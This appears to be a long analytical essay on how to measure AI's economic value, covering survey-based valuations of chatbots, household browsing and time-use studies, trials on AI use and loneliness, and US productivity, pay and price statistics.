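More papers can slow a field down. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers and found that in larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers rarely joined them. They suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on papers they already know. Their study predates chatbots, and AI might now help readers find important new papers as well as increasing the number written. Computer-checked proofs can also save mathematicians some of the work of looking for errors, but a person still has to decide whether a correct result is worth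 building on. The number of results that other researchers reuse would be a better measure of progress than the number of submissions, but that data takes years to collect.

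## What people say AI is worth to them and how it changes their time

GDP values goods and services at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it. If someone uses one to sort out a tax form in ten minutes instead of an hour, GDP doesn't include the 50 minutes saved. To measure these benefits, some researchers ask people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up chatbots, and others record how people spend their time once they have them.

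### Putting a value on something free

Economists at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities are developing GDP-B, a measure that adds consumer surplus to what people pay for goods. Consumer surplus is the benefit people get from a good beyond its price, so GDP-B also counts the benefits of free goods. To estimate this surplus, the economists ask people for the smallest payment they would take to give up a product for a set time, known as their willingness to accept (WTA).

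Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* (2026) explains that WTA measures surplus rather than total value, because a person who gives up a product also stops paying for it. If a $20 monthly subscription is worth $50 a month to someone, they should be willing to give it up for $30, because they also save the $20.

### From one question to $172 billion

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied this method to chatbots. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 American adults who had used generative AI, of whom 1,908 remained after quality checks. The calculation has four steps:

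1. Ask each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month in exchange for a single sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the answers, showing what share of users would refuse each sum.
3. Measure the area under the curve from $0 to $500, which gives the average value per user.
4. Multiply by the number of users and by 12 months.

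A person who refuses $100 to give up a month's access must value it at more than $100. The area therefore adds up, dollar by dollar, the share of users who value access at more than each amount, and that sum equals the average value.

The mean was $124.50 a month. The researchers put the number of users at 115.3 million, or 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64, so the total was:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

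The same method gave a total of $116 billion in July 2025, based on 98.8 million users and a mean valuation of $98. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. All of the growth since March came from new users. The average valuation fell slightly even though more capable models came out in those months, so better models do not automatically make chatbots worth more to the average user. One possible reason is that later adopters tend to value a tool less than early enthusiasts do.

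### Why the typical user's figure is so much smaller

The median user's valuation was $11.48 a month. Using the median instead of the mean gives a total of about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published figure.

A small example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose five people value a month's access at $2, $5, $11, $100 and $500. The median is $11, but the mean is about $124 because two people account for almost all the value. Compensating all five for losing chatbots would take $618, so the mean is the figure to use when estimating the total. The median shows how much a typical user would miss them. The $16 billion is what the total would be if everyone were like the typical user, so it is not an alternative estimate of the actual total.

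Frequency of use made the largest difference to how much people valued AI. The median value was $36.90 higher for regular users than for otherwise similar infrequent users. Using AI for work added about $9, and having a paid subscription added about $3. Income made little difference after controlling for how people used the tools.

The value a typical user places on AI has risen quickly from a very low level. The median was $0.52 in a smaller survey in late 2024. The paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another, but by either figure the median had at least tripled by March 2026.

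### Where the curve runs out of data

The mean depends heavily on the top of the curve, where few people refused. The published mean and median are enough to reconstruct the curve approximately:

share refusing $p = 1 / (1 + (p / 11.48)^0.41)

On this curve, about 73% of users would refuse $1, 51% would refuse $10, 29% would refuse $100 and 18% would refuse $500. It falls so slowly that about $86 of the $124.50 comes from the part above $100. With no upper limit, the area under it would be infinite. The total therefore depends on where the researchers stop counting:

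| Highest monthly value counted | Mean per user | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $39 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative, because 12% of the people offered $500 turned it down and some of them would presumably have wanted more. That is fair, but the curve predicts that about 18% would refuse. With around 270 people offered each sum, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so the curve is probably too high at the top of the range, which would overstate the mean. The mean could therefore be too high or too low, and $172 billion is best treated as a rough estimate.

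### Other reasons for doubt

Nobody surveyed received money or lost access to AI. People may refuse an imaginary $50 that they would take in cash, or accept it without thinking about a month of work without AI. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that any such bias probably affected each survey equally, which makes the growth in AI's estimated value more reliable than its level. They could test the level by carrying out some of the offers at random and telling respondents in advance that their answers might count.

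Respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They may be keener on technology than most Americans, even though the sample matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers took the number of users from a separate national survey, which corrects for this bias in the user count but not in the value each user places on AI. On the other hand, the total leaves out users over 64, which lowers it.

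Nearly half of the respondents (48.6%) used AI for their jobs. An accountant might refuse $200 to give up AI for a month because they would have to work late without it. That benefit is real, but it comes from paid work, and any extra output already counts in GDP, so adding the $200 to GDP would count part of the gain twice. The survey did not ask people to value private and work use separately, so the double-counted share of the $172 billion is unknown.

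People may also value a product partly because others have it. The survey asked about losing access alone while everyone else kept it. A job applicant might pay a lot for cover letter help that rivals also have, but lose little if nobody had it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind among American college students in 2023. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Chatbots are less social than TikTok, so the effect is probably weaker for them, but it could matter for homework and job applications.

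Habit may also inflate the value people put on a service. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who were paid to stop using Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections had better well-being, and that afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less. A later field experiment, described by Brookings (2026), attributes about a third of social media use to self-control problems that habit makes worse. Some people's valuations of chatbots may also fall after a break, though people are less likely to regret a habit of using a chatbot for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

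Other omissions make the estimate too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that losing AI for a year might be more than 12 times as bad for people as losing it for a month, and that respondents may have forgotten the AI built into search engines and other services. They also say their estimate is not a full account of welfare because it excludes developers' profits and side effects such as lost expertise.

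### Do users still gain far more than developers earn?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the surplus far exceeds what consumers pay. They compare a surplus of $172 billion with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion, a ratio of 12 to 1. But the revenue figure is a forecast for 2025 that the research firm Gartner published in July of that year, and the industry has grown a great deal since. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

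That $100 billion is not directly comparable to the $14.2 billion, because it includes sales to businesses and to customers outside the United States. If American consumers supplied a fifth of it, their $183 billion surplus would be about 9 times the $20 billion they paid each year. If they supplied half, it would be less than 4 times what they paid. Consumers probably still gain more than they pay, mainly because three-quarters of the users surveyed had no paid subscription. But the 2026 revenues make the ratio much less certain, and they lend little support to the prediction that developers will keep only about 3% of the value, the share Nordhaus found for earlier innovations.

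### More leisure on home computers

Browsing records don't depend on how people respond to hypothetical offers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data from more than 200,000 American households that let the media company Comscore record the websites they visited on home computers between 2021 and 2024. Its main results are based on 42,886 of those households.

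The researchers first had a language model sort the 160,000 most visited websites by purpose. Productive sites included those for education, job hunting, shopping and finance, while leisure sites included those for social media, games and films. A third group, including YouTube and Yahoo, served both purposes.

Simply comparing households that adopted ChatGPT with those that did not would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, even though the chatbot did not cause the extra time. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affects whether a household adopts ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect its later browsing. Their instrument was the share of a household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites a chatbot could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site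 Quizlet.

Households that did one standard deviation more of this browsing were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew about 4% more than other households' between 2022 and 2024, but the change in their productive browsing was no different. If ChatGPT is the only reason for the extra leisure browsing, the whole 4% rise must come from the extra 2.5 in every 100 households that adopted it. Those households' leisure browsing must then have risen to about 4.5 times its previous level.

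Such a large effect is hard to believe for ordinary users, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 times to 18 times. The finding that productive time did not change is also imprecise, since its interval runs from a fall of about 60% to a near tripling. The change in how households divided their browsing time is clearer. The leisure share rose by about 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by about 21, with less time on search engines and news sites and more on games.

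Households seem to have used ChatGPT for productive tasks rather than entertainment. In the half-hours when they used it, about 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, compared with 55% for similar households that never used it. Blank and colleagues conclude that people finished their online chores faster and spent the time saved on fun.

### How large is the efficiency gain?

The browsing data show how much time people spent but not how many chores they finished, so the researchers used a model to estimate how much more efficient people became. When bad weather keeps people indoors and their browsing rises by 10%, leisure browsing rises by about 14% and productive browsing by about 9%. Adopters' leisure browsing rose a lot, so by that pattern their productive browsing should have too, but it did not. In the model, greater efficiency explains the difference. The researchers' preferred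 estimate is an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%.

Other assumptions in the same paper give estimates from about 1% to 176%. The result depends on how quickly extra online tasks lose value to a household and on how much ChatGPT also improves leisure.

The percentages are also "scaled" gains, the paper's term for figures that shrink the true speed-up by an amount that depends on those same assumptions. Reversing the scaling gives a speed-up of at least 23 times for every combination of assumptions in the paper, and about 32 times for the one behind the 76%. A chatbot might find a plumbing tip that quickly, but no household does all its online chores 23 times faster. Most likely, the estimated rise in leisure is too large, and the model turns it into an even less plausible gain in efficiency.

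The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Households that were better placed to use ChatGPT shifted towards leisure, and the difference appeared only after its release. Michael Blank, one of the researchers, says in SIEPR's *AI's big productivity boost?* that the optimistic reading is that AI helps people get through tedious tasks, while the pessimistic one is that they do not seem to spend the time they save learning new skills.

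The data cover only home computers, so they miss phones, where many people use chatbots, and everything people do offline. A household that replaced an hour of television with an hour of Netflix on a laptop would appear in the data to have gained leisure. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out an online errand such as comparing and ordering products. If these agents work well, the time saved today could be much larger than the data show.

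Younger and richer households were more likely to use ChatGPT:

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Older | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Younger | 14.1% | 24.1% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, and in percentage points the income gap did grow from 4.9 to 7.0 and the age gap from 7.8 to 13.5. In relative terms, the income gap narrowed slightly because use grew faster among low-income households. The figures exclude phones, so they may understate use among people who do not own a computer.

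### Which household tasks people bring to AI

Google has much more recent data on what people ask AI, but the data don't measure how people benefit. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. More than 86% of conversations in its chatbot and AI search were unrelated to paid work. Worldwide, leisure and socialising accounted for 26% of all conversations, education for 21% and household activities for 11%.

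Like Coyle and colleagues, the researchers then compared each activity's share of the American conversations with its share of people's time in the American Time Use Survey, leaving out work and sleep.

| Activity | Share of conversations, compared with share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | almost 20 times as large |
| Professional and personal care services | more than 7 times as large |
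| Education | 5.8 times as large |
| Shopping | nearly 3 times as large |
| Leisure and socialising, household activities | roughly equal |
| Eating and drinking | about one-eighteenth |

Among specific activities, people used AI most disproportionately for homework, health questions, comparison shopping, financial services, and appliance and car repairs, and least so for television, washing, cleaning and laundry. When people in the data used AI for time-consuming chores, it was therefore mostly for planning, such as making a shopping list or a cleaning schedule.

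*LifeVal* (2026), a set of tests for AI models on everyday tasks, rests on the same distinction. It does not weight tasks by time alone, because an AI model can give advice on sleeping or eating but cannot do either for anyone. A task that takes two hours a year may matter more, since someone who misses a deadline for a visa or a benefit can lose far more than the hours the form would have taken.

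About half of the conversations on medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside office hours. For people who cannot phone an office during the working day, getting a correct answer in the evening may be worth more than any time saved.

The ratio compares the number of conversations about an activity with the time people spend on it, so a high ratio does not by itself show that AI is especially useful for that activity. One question about a parking fine counts as much as one about a two-hour film. The researchers also found that AI conversations span activities covering 98% of waking time. This means that people ask at least some questions about almost everything they do, not that AI helps them for most of the day.

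Iscenko and colleagues also estimated what the time savings might be worth. Americans spend about 17.8 hours a week on unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and childcare. If AI saved 0.5% of that, or about five minutes a week, and each hour were worth $12.02, the gain would be $56 a year per adult and $15 billion for the country. A saving of 5% would be worth $149 billion.

The percentages are assumptions, and Iscenko and colleagues stress that a finished conversation does not guarantee that someone saved time or achieved their goal. They note that their result is consistent with the survey's $172 billion, but this is weak support because their range is wide enough to fit many figures. The survey also counted leisure and work, which their estimate leaves out.

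### Chatbots, loneliness and well-being

Having people actually give up AI gives better evidence than asking what they would accept to do so. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT mainly to get things done rather than for company.

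People who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person and reported more support from others. Their emotional state, overall well-being and time spent working did not clearly change.

The explanation may be simple. When asked how their social lives had changed, 8% of those who gave up AI said they turned to friends, relatives or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Others said they used their devices less. Asking a neighbour how to fix a tap takes longer than asking ChatGPT, but the conversation may be worth something in itself, and estimates of time saved don't count its loss.

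Working time did not change. If AI had been saving these people several hours a week, they might have had to work longer without it. But they may have got less done in the same hours, which the trial did not measure.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the trial's result. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who expected a break to do them good may have reported that it did. The trial also admitted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week (about $173 a month). About a quarter of users would refuse that amount on the Stanford curve, so the trial excluded the people who value AI most. The effect was small, and if giving up AI made no difference, an effect at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

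Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. However, 76% of the people who had given up AI for two weeks answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the others. If lonelier people were less likely to reply in one group than the other, this result could be misleading.

Other randomized trials compared different kinds of chatbot use, so they cannot show whether people would be better off without any. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than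 the hobby group's.

The advice was rarely unsafe, so bad advice is not an obvious explanation. A single conversation may be too little to change how someone feels weeks later, and some problems have no quick solution. Even so, the result is a reason not to count advice as a benefit just because people follow it. In the comparison group, 60% also reported following advice, although their chatbot was instructed to talk about hobbies.

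*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot by text or with one of two voices, and talked about personal or other topics. Neither the format nor the topic significantly affected loneliness, social contact or dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use it more had worse results on average, but usage was not randomly assigned, so this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

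Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so was followed by more loneliness, which suggests that each contributes to the other. The study did not assign participants to use chatbots, so other changes in their lives could explain part of the pattern.

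The trials and the valuation survey are compatible, because people can want a convenient tool even if it makes their social lives slightly worse, as many did with Facebook. But the results rule out treating the $183 billion as a measure of happiness. In the best randomized evidence so far, people who gave up AI for two weeks showed no clear loss of well-being, which is surprising if the average user would want more than $100 a month to go without it.

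### What people think of AI for themselves and for society

People's opinions about AI depend on whether you ask about their own lives or everyone's. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 20% of AI users thought it very or somewhat likely that automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years, while 64% thought it unlikely. So most users were not weighing the value of a chatbot against an expected loss of their own job.

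The wider public has been gloomier. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Half also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to improve this ability.

The Pew questions covered society and the future, and many respondents rarely or never used AI, so the answers do not show that AI had made respondents' own lives worse. A poll can show more about benefits if it asks users to name something AI has changed for them in the past year, such as a bill, a diagnosis or a school result, because researchers can check some of the answers against records.

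## National statistics on productivity, prices and household bills

American workers produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The bureau's first estimate, in November's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%. Higher output per hour lets pay rise, prices fall or working hours shorten, so economists look first at productivity for signs of AI's economic benefits. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. It has recovered from a weak period to roughly its normal post-war pace, and economists disagree about how much of the recovery is due to AI.

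### How the bureau calculates output per hour

The bureau divides an index of real output by an index of hours worked, so for small changes:

productivity growth ≈ growth in real output − growth in hours worked

Over the year to the third quarter, output grew 2.6% and hours grew 0.2%, so output per hour grew 2.4%. Real output is the value of what firms produce after removing price changes, so any error in measuring prices causes an error in measured productivity. If firms' sales rise 5% and the price index rises 3%, measured real output grows about 2%. But if the products also became 1% better and the price index didn't capture the improvement, real output actually grew about 3%.

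The bureau also reports quarterly changes at an annual rate, meaning the growth if the same pace lasted a year. The third quarter's 4.9% rate, the fastest since 2020, corresponds to a rise of about 1.2% in three months.

The headline productivity series covers nonfarm businesses and leaves out government, nonprofit organisations and private households. A state school, benefit office or nonprofit hospital could therefore double what it achieves in an hour without changing the figure.

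### Revisions larger than the expected effect

The bureau revises its estimates as better data arrive, sometimes by a lot. The release for the fourth quarter of 2025, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, lowered that quarter's estimated growth by one percentage point.

| Productivity growth | Earlier estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | 4.9% | 5.2% |
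| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Whole of 2025 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. It left its output estimates unchanged, so its productivity estimates rose.

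The latest revision, 0.3 points, is about four times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI, so one year's figure cannot test his forecast. Even a gain of half a point a year takes several years to show clearly in the data.

The yearly figures don't show a steady acceleration in productivity growth. Productivity grew 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group, and 2.1% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 2.2% higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026*, 2026).

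### The case that a take-off is visible

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on productivity was now visible. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas's running review of the research, statisticians had just cut their estimate of US job growth by about 403,000, while GDP was growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. More output from fewer workers than previously thought means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade.

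Later figures were lower. The bureau put growth for 2025 at 2.1%, and nonfarm business output grew at only 1.5% in the fourth quarter. The job revision also has little effect, because removing 403,000 jobs from nearly 160 million gives a one-time increase of only about 0.25% in output per worker. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the data are noisy and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

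The broader claim that productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s has held up. Brynjolfsson has a public bet with the economist Robert Gordon that it will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, a newsletter post by one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors. Growth has averaged 2.3% for nearly seven years, so Brynjolfsson would win if it averaged about 0.8% for the rest of the decade. Winning the bet would not show that AI caused the growth, because almost three of the ten years had passed before ChatGPT launched.

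Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures. In March 2026 he came to agree with Brynjolfsson, citing the upward revisions and the growing number of studies of individual businesses. By then, productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had forecast just before the pandemic.

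Furman still thinks the effect is small. In July, he told the Chinese outlet Yicai that AI had perhaps added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Productivity grew about 14% over that period, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth, or about an eighth of the growth above the old 1.5% pace. In November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the signs of higher productivity were visible "if you squint".

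### One sector that has sped up

The best evidence for an effect of AI comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy and a sector average of 7.7% since 2010.

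The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. If it grew six percentage points faster than usual, it would add about 0.4 points to national growth, a little under half of the gap between the latest rate of 2.2% and the average of 1.2% since 2010. The contribution is probably somewhat smaller, because inflation-adjusted figures overstate the size of a sector whose prices have fallen.

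This extra growth does not show that other businesses are using AI well. The information sector includes companies that sell AI and the data centres that run it, so some of the extra output is AI itself. Output per worker also rises when companies buy more computers for each employee, even if employees work the same way as before.

### The sceptics

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", according to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). The remark echoes the economist Robert Solow's famous 1987 comment about computers, and *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) draws the same parallel. The comparison does not settle much, because computers did eventually raise productivity, in the late 1990s.

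Slok has two main pieces of evidence. Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* uses total factor productivity (TFP), which accounts for capital as well as labour. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* reports that AI has brought no financial gain to American companies outside the tech sector.

Profits are weaker evidence of whether the public has benefited. If competition forces firms to pass on their savings, customers gain and profits stay flat. Employees might also use the gain to make their workday easier, as many seem to have done in South Korea.

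In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in July 2026, Philip Luck attributes the rise in US productivity to labour hoarding. Many firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later let the number shrink. If a restaurant that needs nine staff has ten, and one leaves, it serves as many customers as before and output per worker rises 11% without any new technology.

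Luck compared industries using six measures of their exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of the measures predicted which industries had slower growth in hours worked or faster productivity growth after 2022. Labour hoarding, or keeping more workers than needed, did predict the slowdown in hours. Luck also cites a measure of total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how intensively people and machines were used, that rose 0.07% in the year to early 2026. The economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that TFP growth had turned negative.

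Luck's industry data stop in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and Luck accepts that the data rule out only effects large enough to affect whole industries by then. Hoarding of workers also becomes a weaker explanation for the productivity pickup each year, because firms can shed their surplus workers only once, and productivity was still growing at 2.4% four years after the pickup began.

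### Does the building boom explain the growth?

Another sceptical argument is that spending on AI raises output directly, whether or not AI makes anyone more efficient. Americans are investing about $840 billion a year in data centres and their equipment, or roughly 2.5% of GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much of this investment has added to GDP.

By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards US output, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of rising share prices on spending. Spread over more than two years, a 0.3% gain is too small to explain productivity growth above 2% a year, and some of that gain came from people working more hours.

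If the boom stopped and AI share prices fell back, growth in the model would drop by about half a percentage point the following year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects the boost to fade soon.

Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the faster productivity growth, about 2.2% a year, from mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. AI may have helped sustain it, but something else must have started it.

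| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Figures so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI take-off | Output speeds up and productivity growth keeps rising | Output grew 2.6% in the past year, about the average since 2019 |
| Release of hoarded labour | Productivity growth fades as hiring returns to normal | It has not faded, but hours have hardly grown |
| Spending on data centres | Growth drops when building slows | Building has not slowed |
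| No payoff outside technology | Productivity in other industries stays on its old path | Manufacturing fell 0.1% in the past year, but it was already weak |

One strong quarter is not enough to confirm a take-off. In the late 1990s, output grew about 5% a year for five years, compared with its usual 3%. Slok and Luck would find it hard to explain away a similar run in which gains spread to industries that use AI but don't produce it. For now, Furman's estimate of a small contribution from AI fits the evidence best.

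### What firms report, in the United States and abroad

Surveys of firms avoid some of the problems with national totals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

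Inaki Aldasoro and colleagues found a more positive result in a study of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024, which Imas summarises. They estimate that adopting AI raised a firm's productivity by 4% on average. Because better firms adopt AI first, they matched each firm with a similar American one to isolate AI's effect. If firms producing a third of Europe's output had adopted AI, productivity there would be about 1.3% higher in total, or roughly 0.3 points a year. Much of that AI must have been specialised systems, since the study begins three years before ChatGPT.

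Estimates from a survey of nearly 750 American finance chiefs fall in between. Their companies' revenue implied that AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives believed the gains were much larger.

Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a US Senate committee that faster tasks do not automatically lead to higher productivity or pay. Estimates based on time saved can miss this, since some assume that workers use all the saved time productively (The Economist, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*). One such estimate, from 2025, put the productivity gain since ChatGPT's launch at up to 1.3%, while the Penn Wharton Budget Model put AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth in 2025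 at 0.01 percentage points.

### What the statistics miss

Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue in *Making AI Count* (2025) that official figures are poorly suited to measuring AI's effects on quality, on people's time and on output that has no meaningful price. The figures can therefore miss real benefits in any of these areas.

Changes in quality are hard to measure because statisticians have to separate improvements in a product from increases in its price. A $20 chatbot subscription buys far more in 2026 than it did in 2023, but it adds the same $20 to spending. Unless the price index falls to reflect the improvement, measured real output doesn't rise. Carollo and colleagues found that software prices have gone up, perhaps partly because of new AI features. If statisticians count the whole increase as inflation, they understate what customers are getting.

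Greater variety is also hard to count. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 as authors began using language models. Average quality fell, but the best 1,000 monthly releases in each category were better than before. The researchers estimate that readers could eventually get 25% to 50% more value from the larger choice, even if they spend no more on books.

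GDP can even fall when people do more for themselves. Someone who uses a free chatbot to write a letter to their landlord, instead of paying a lawyer $200, gets the letter and keeps the $200, but GDP is $200 lower unless they spend the money on something else.

Public services are the hardest to measure because nobody pays a market price for a benefit decision or a lesson. US statisticians mostly value government output at what it costs to produce, so an office that handles the same claims with fewer staff appears to produce less. The UK measures some services directly, for example by counting pupils taught and operations performed, but these counts don't rise when the teaching improves.

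These gaps existed long before AI. They can explain disappointing productivity figures only if AI has made them wider, which is plausible for free chatbots but much less so for factories or warehouses. They also make it harder to show that AI has failed, because the unmeasured benefits could be large or small.

### Who receives the gain

Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. For someone earning $30 an hour, that is an extra 21 cents an hour, compared with 72 cents if pay had grown as fast as output per hour. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) describes the same gap.

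Part of the gap arises because the bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what firms produce. When consumer prices rise faster than the prices of firms' products, workers' pay buys less even if they keep the same share of what they produce.

But workers' share of income has fallen too. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the *International Business Times* reported in December. 2026 is on course to be the first year in which they make up less than half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share at 52.7%, the lowest since its series began in 1947. This figure is higher because it covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

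Companies and their shareholders received more, with profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rising 18.7% in a year. Furman attributes about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's launch to seven companies.

AI probably explains some of the fall in labour's share of income, since companies selling chips and computing power have made large profits. However, that share was already drifting down before chatbots existed, and the studies of workers don't show that using AI lowers pay. In Denmark, using AI had no measurable effect on pay, and European firms that adopted AI paid higher wages. Comparing labour's share at firms that adopted AI with its share at similar firms that didn't would show whether AI itself is shifting income towards owners.

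In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, a reply to the economist Paul Krugman, Smith (2026) argues that the boom benefits more than a rich few. Smith points to the internet, which Krugman once expected to matter no more than the fax machine. Later research linked the internet to large gains for consumers, mainly through online shopping and cheaper, easier communication. Lower prices would be the clearest sign that AI is bringing similar gains.

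Software is the first place to look for AI's effect on prices, because programmers use AI more than almost anyone. Software prices have risen so far. This is evidence against companies quickly passing on savings from AI to customers, although better features and strong demand from AI companies may explain some of the increase.

### Dearer phones, computers and loans

AI has already raised the price of some consumer goods. Data centres need huge numbers of memory chips, which phones and laptops also use. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites the research firm IDC's estimate that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and sales of phones and computers to fall by about 14% each.

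At that rate a $400 phone would cost $516, and the extra $116 comes to about $39 a year over three years of use. The median chatbot user in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey valued access at about $138 a year, so the typical American user may still benefit overall. People who never use a chatbot pay the extra $39 a year and get nothing for it.

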